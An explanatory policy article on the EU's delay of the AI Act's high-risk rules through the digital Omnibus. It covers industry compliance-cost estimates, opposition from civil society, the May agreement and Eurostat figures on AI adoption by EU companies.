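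In the title of a February 2026 policy paper, DIGITALEUROPE called the Omnibus "a necessary pause to enable real simplification". It has also estimated that complying with the AI Act costs €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is more than six times the Commission's upper estimate for 2025 and close to the cost the Commission expected if every AI system had to comply.

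More than a hundred civil-society groups opposed the wider Omnibus package in November 2025 as a rollback of digital rights. In January 2026 the data protection authorities supported simplification but asked legislators to keep the delay as short as possible. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May. In *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, the European Commission welcomed the deal as making the rules friendlier to innovation while preserving their benefits for safety and fundamental rights.

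The delay weakens the Commission's claim about legal certainty. Companies spent months preparing for a deadline without the standards that were supposed to guide them, and the deadline then moved at the last minute. The delay does not show that the requirements themselves hold back innovation, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

It is also too early to say whether the rules create trust. The share of EU companies using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. This shows that AI can spread without the high-risk rules, but the figures do not separate hiring or credit scoring from uses such as drafting text, where trust may matter less. Evidence will also come slowly after December 2027. High-risk systems already on the market by then generally need to comply only if their design changes significantly, so for some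 time employers will choose between hiring tools that have gone through conformity assessment and older ones that have not.
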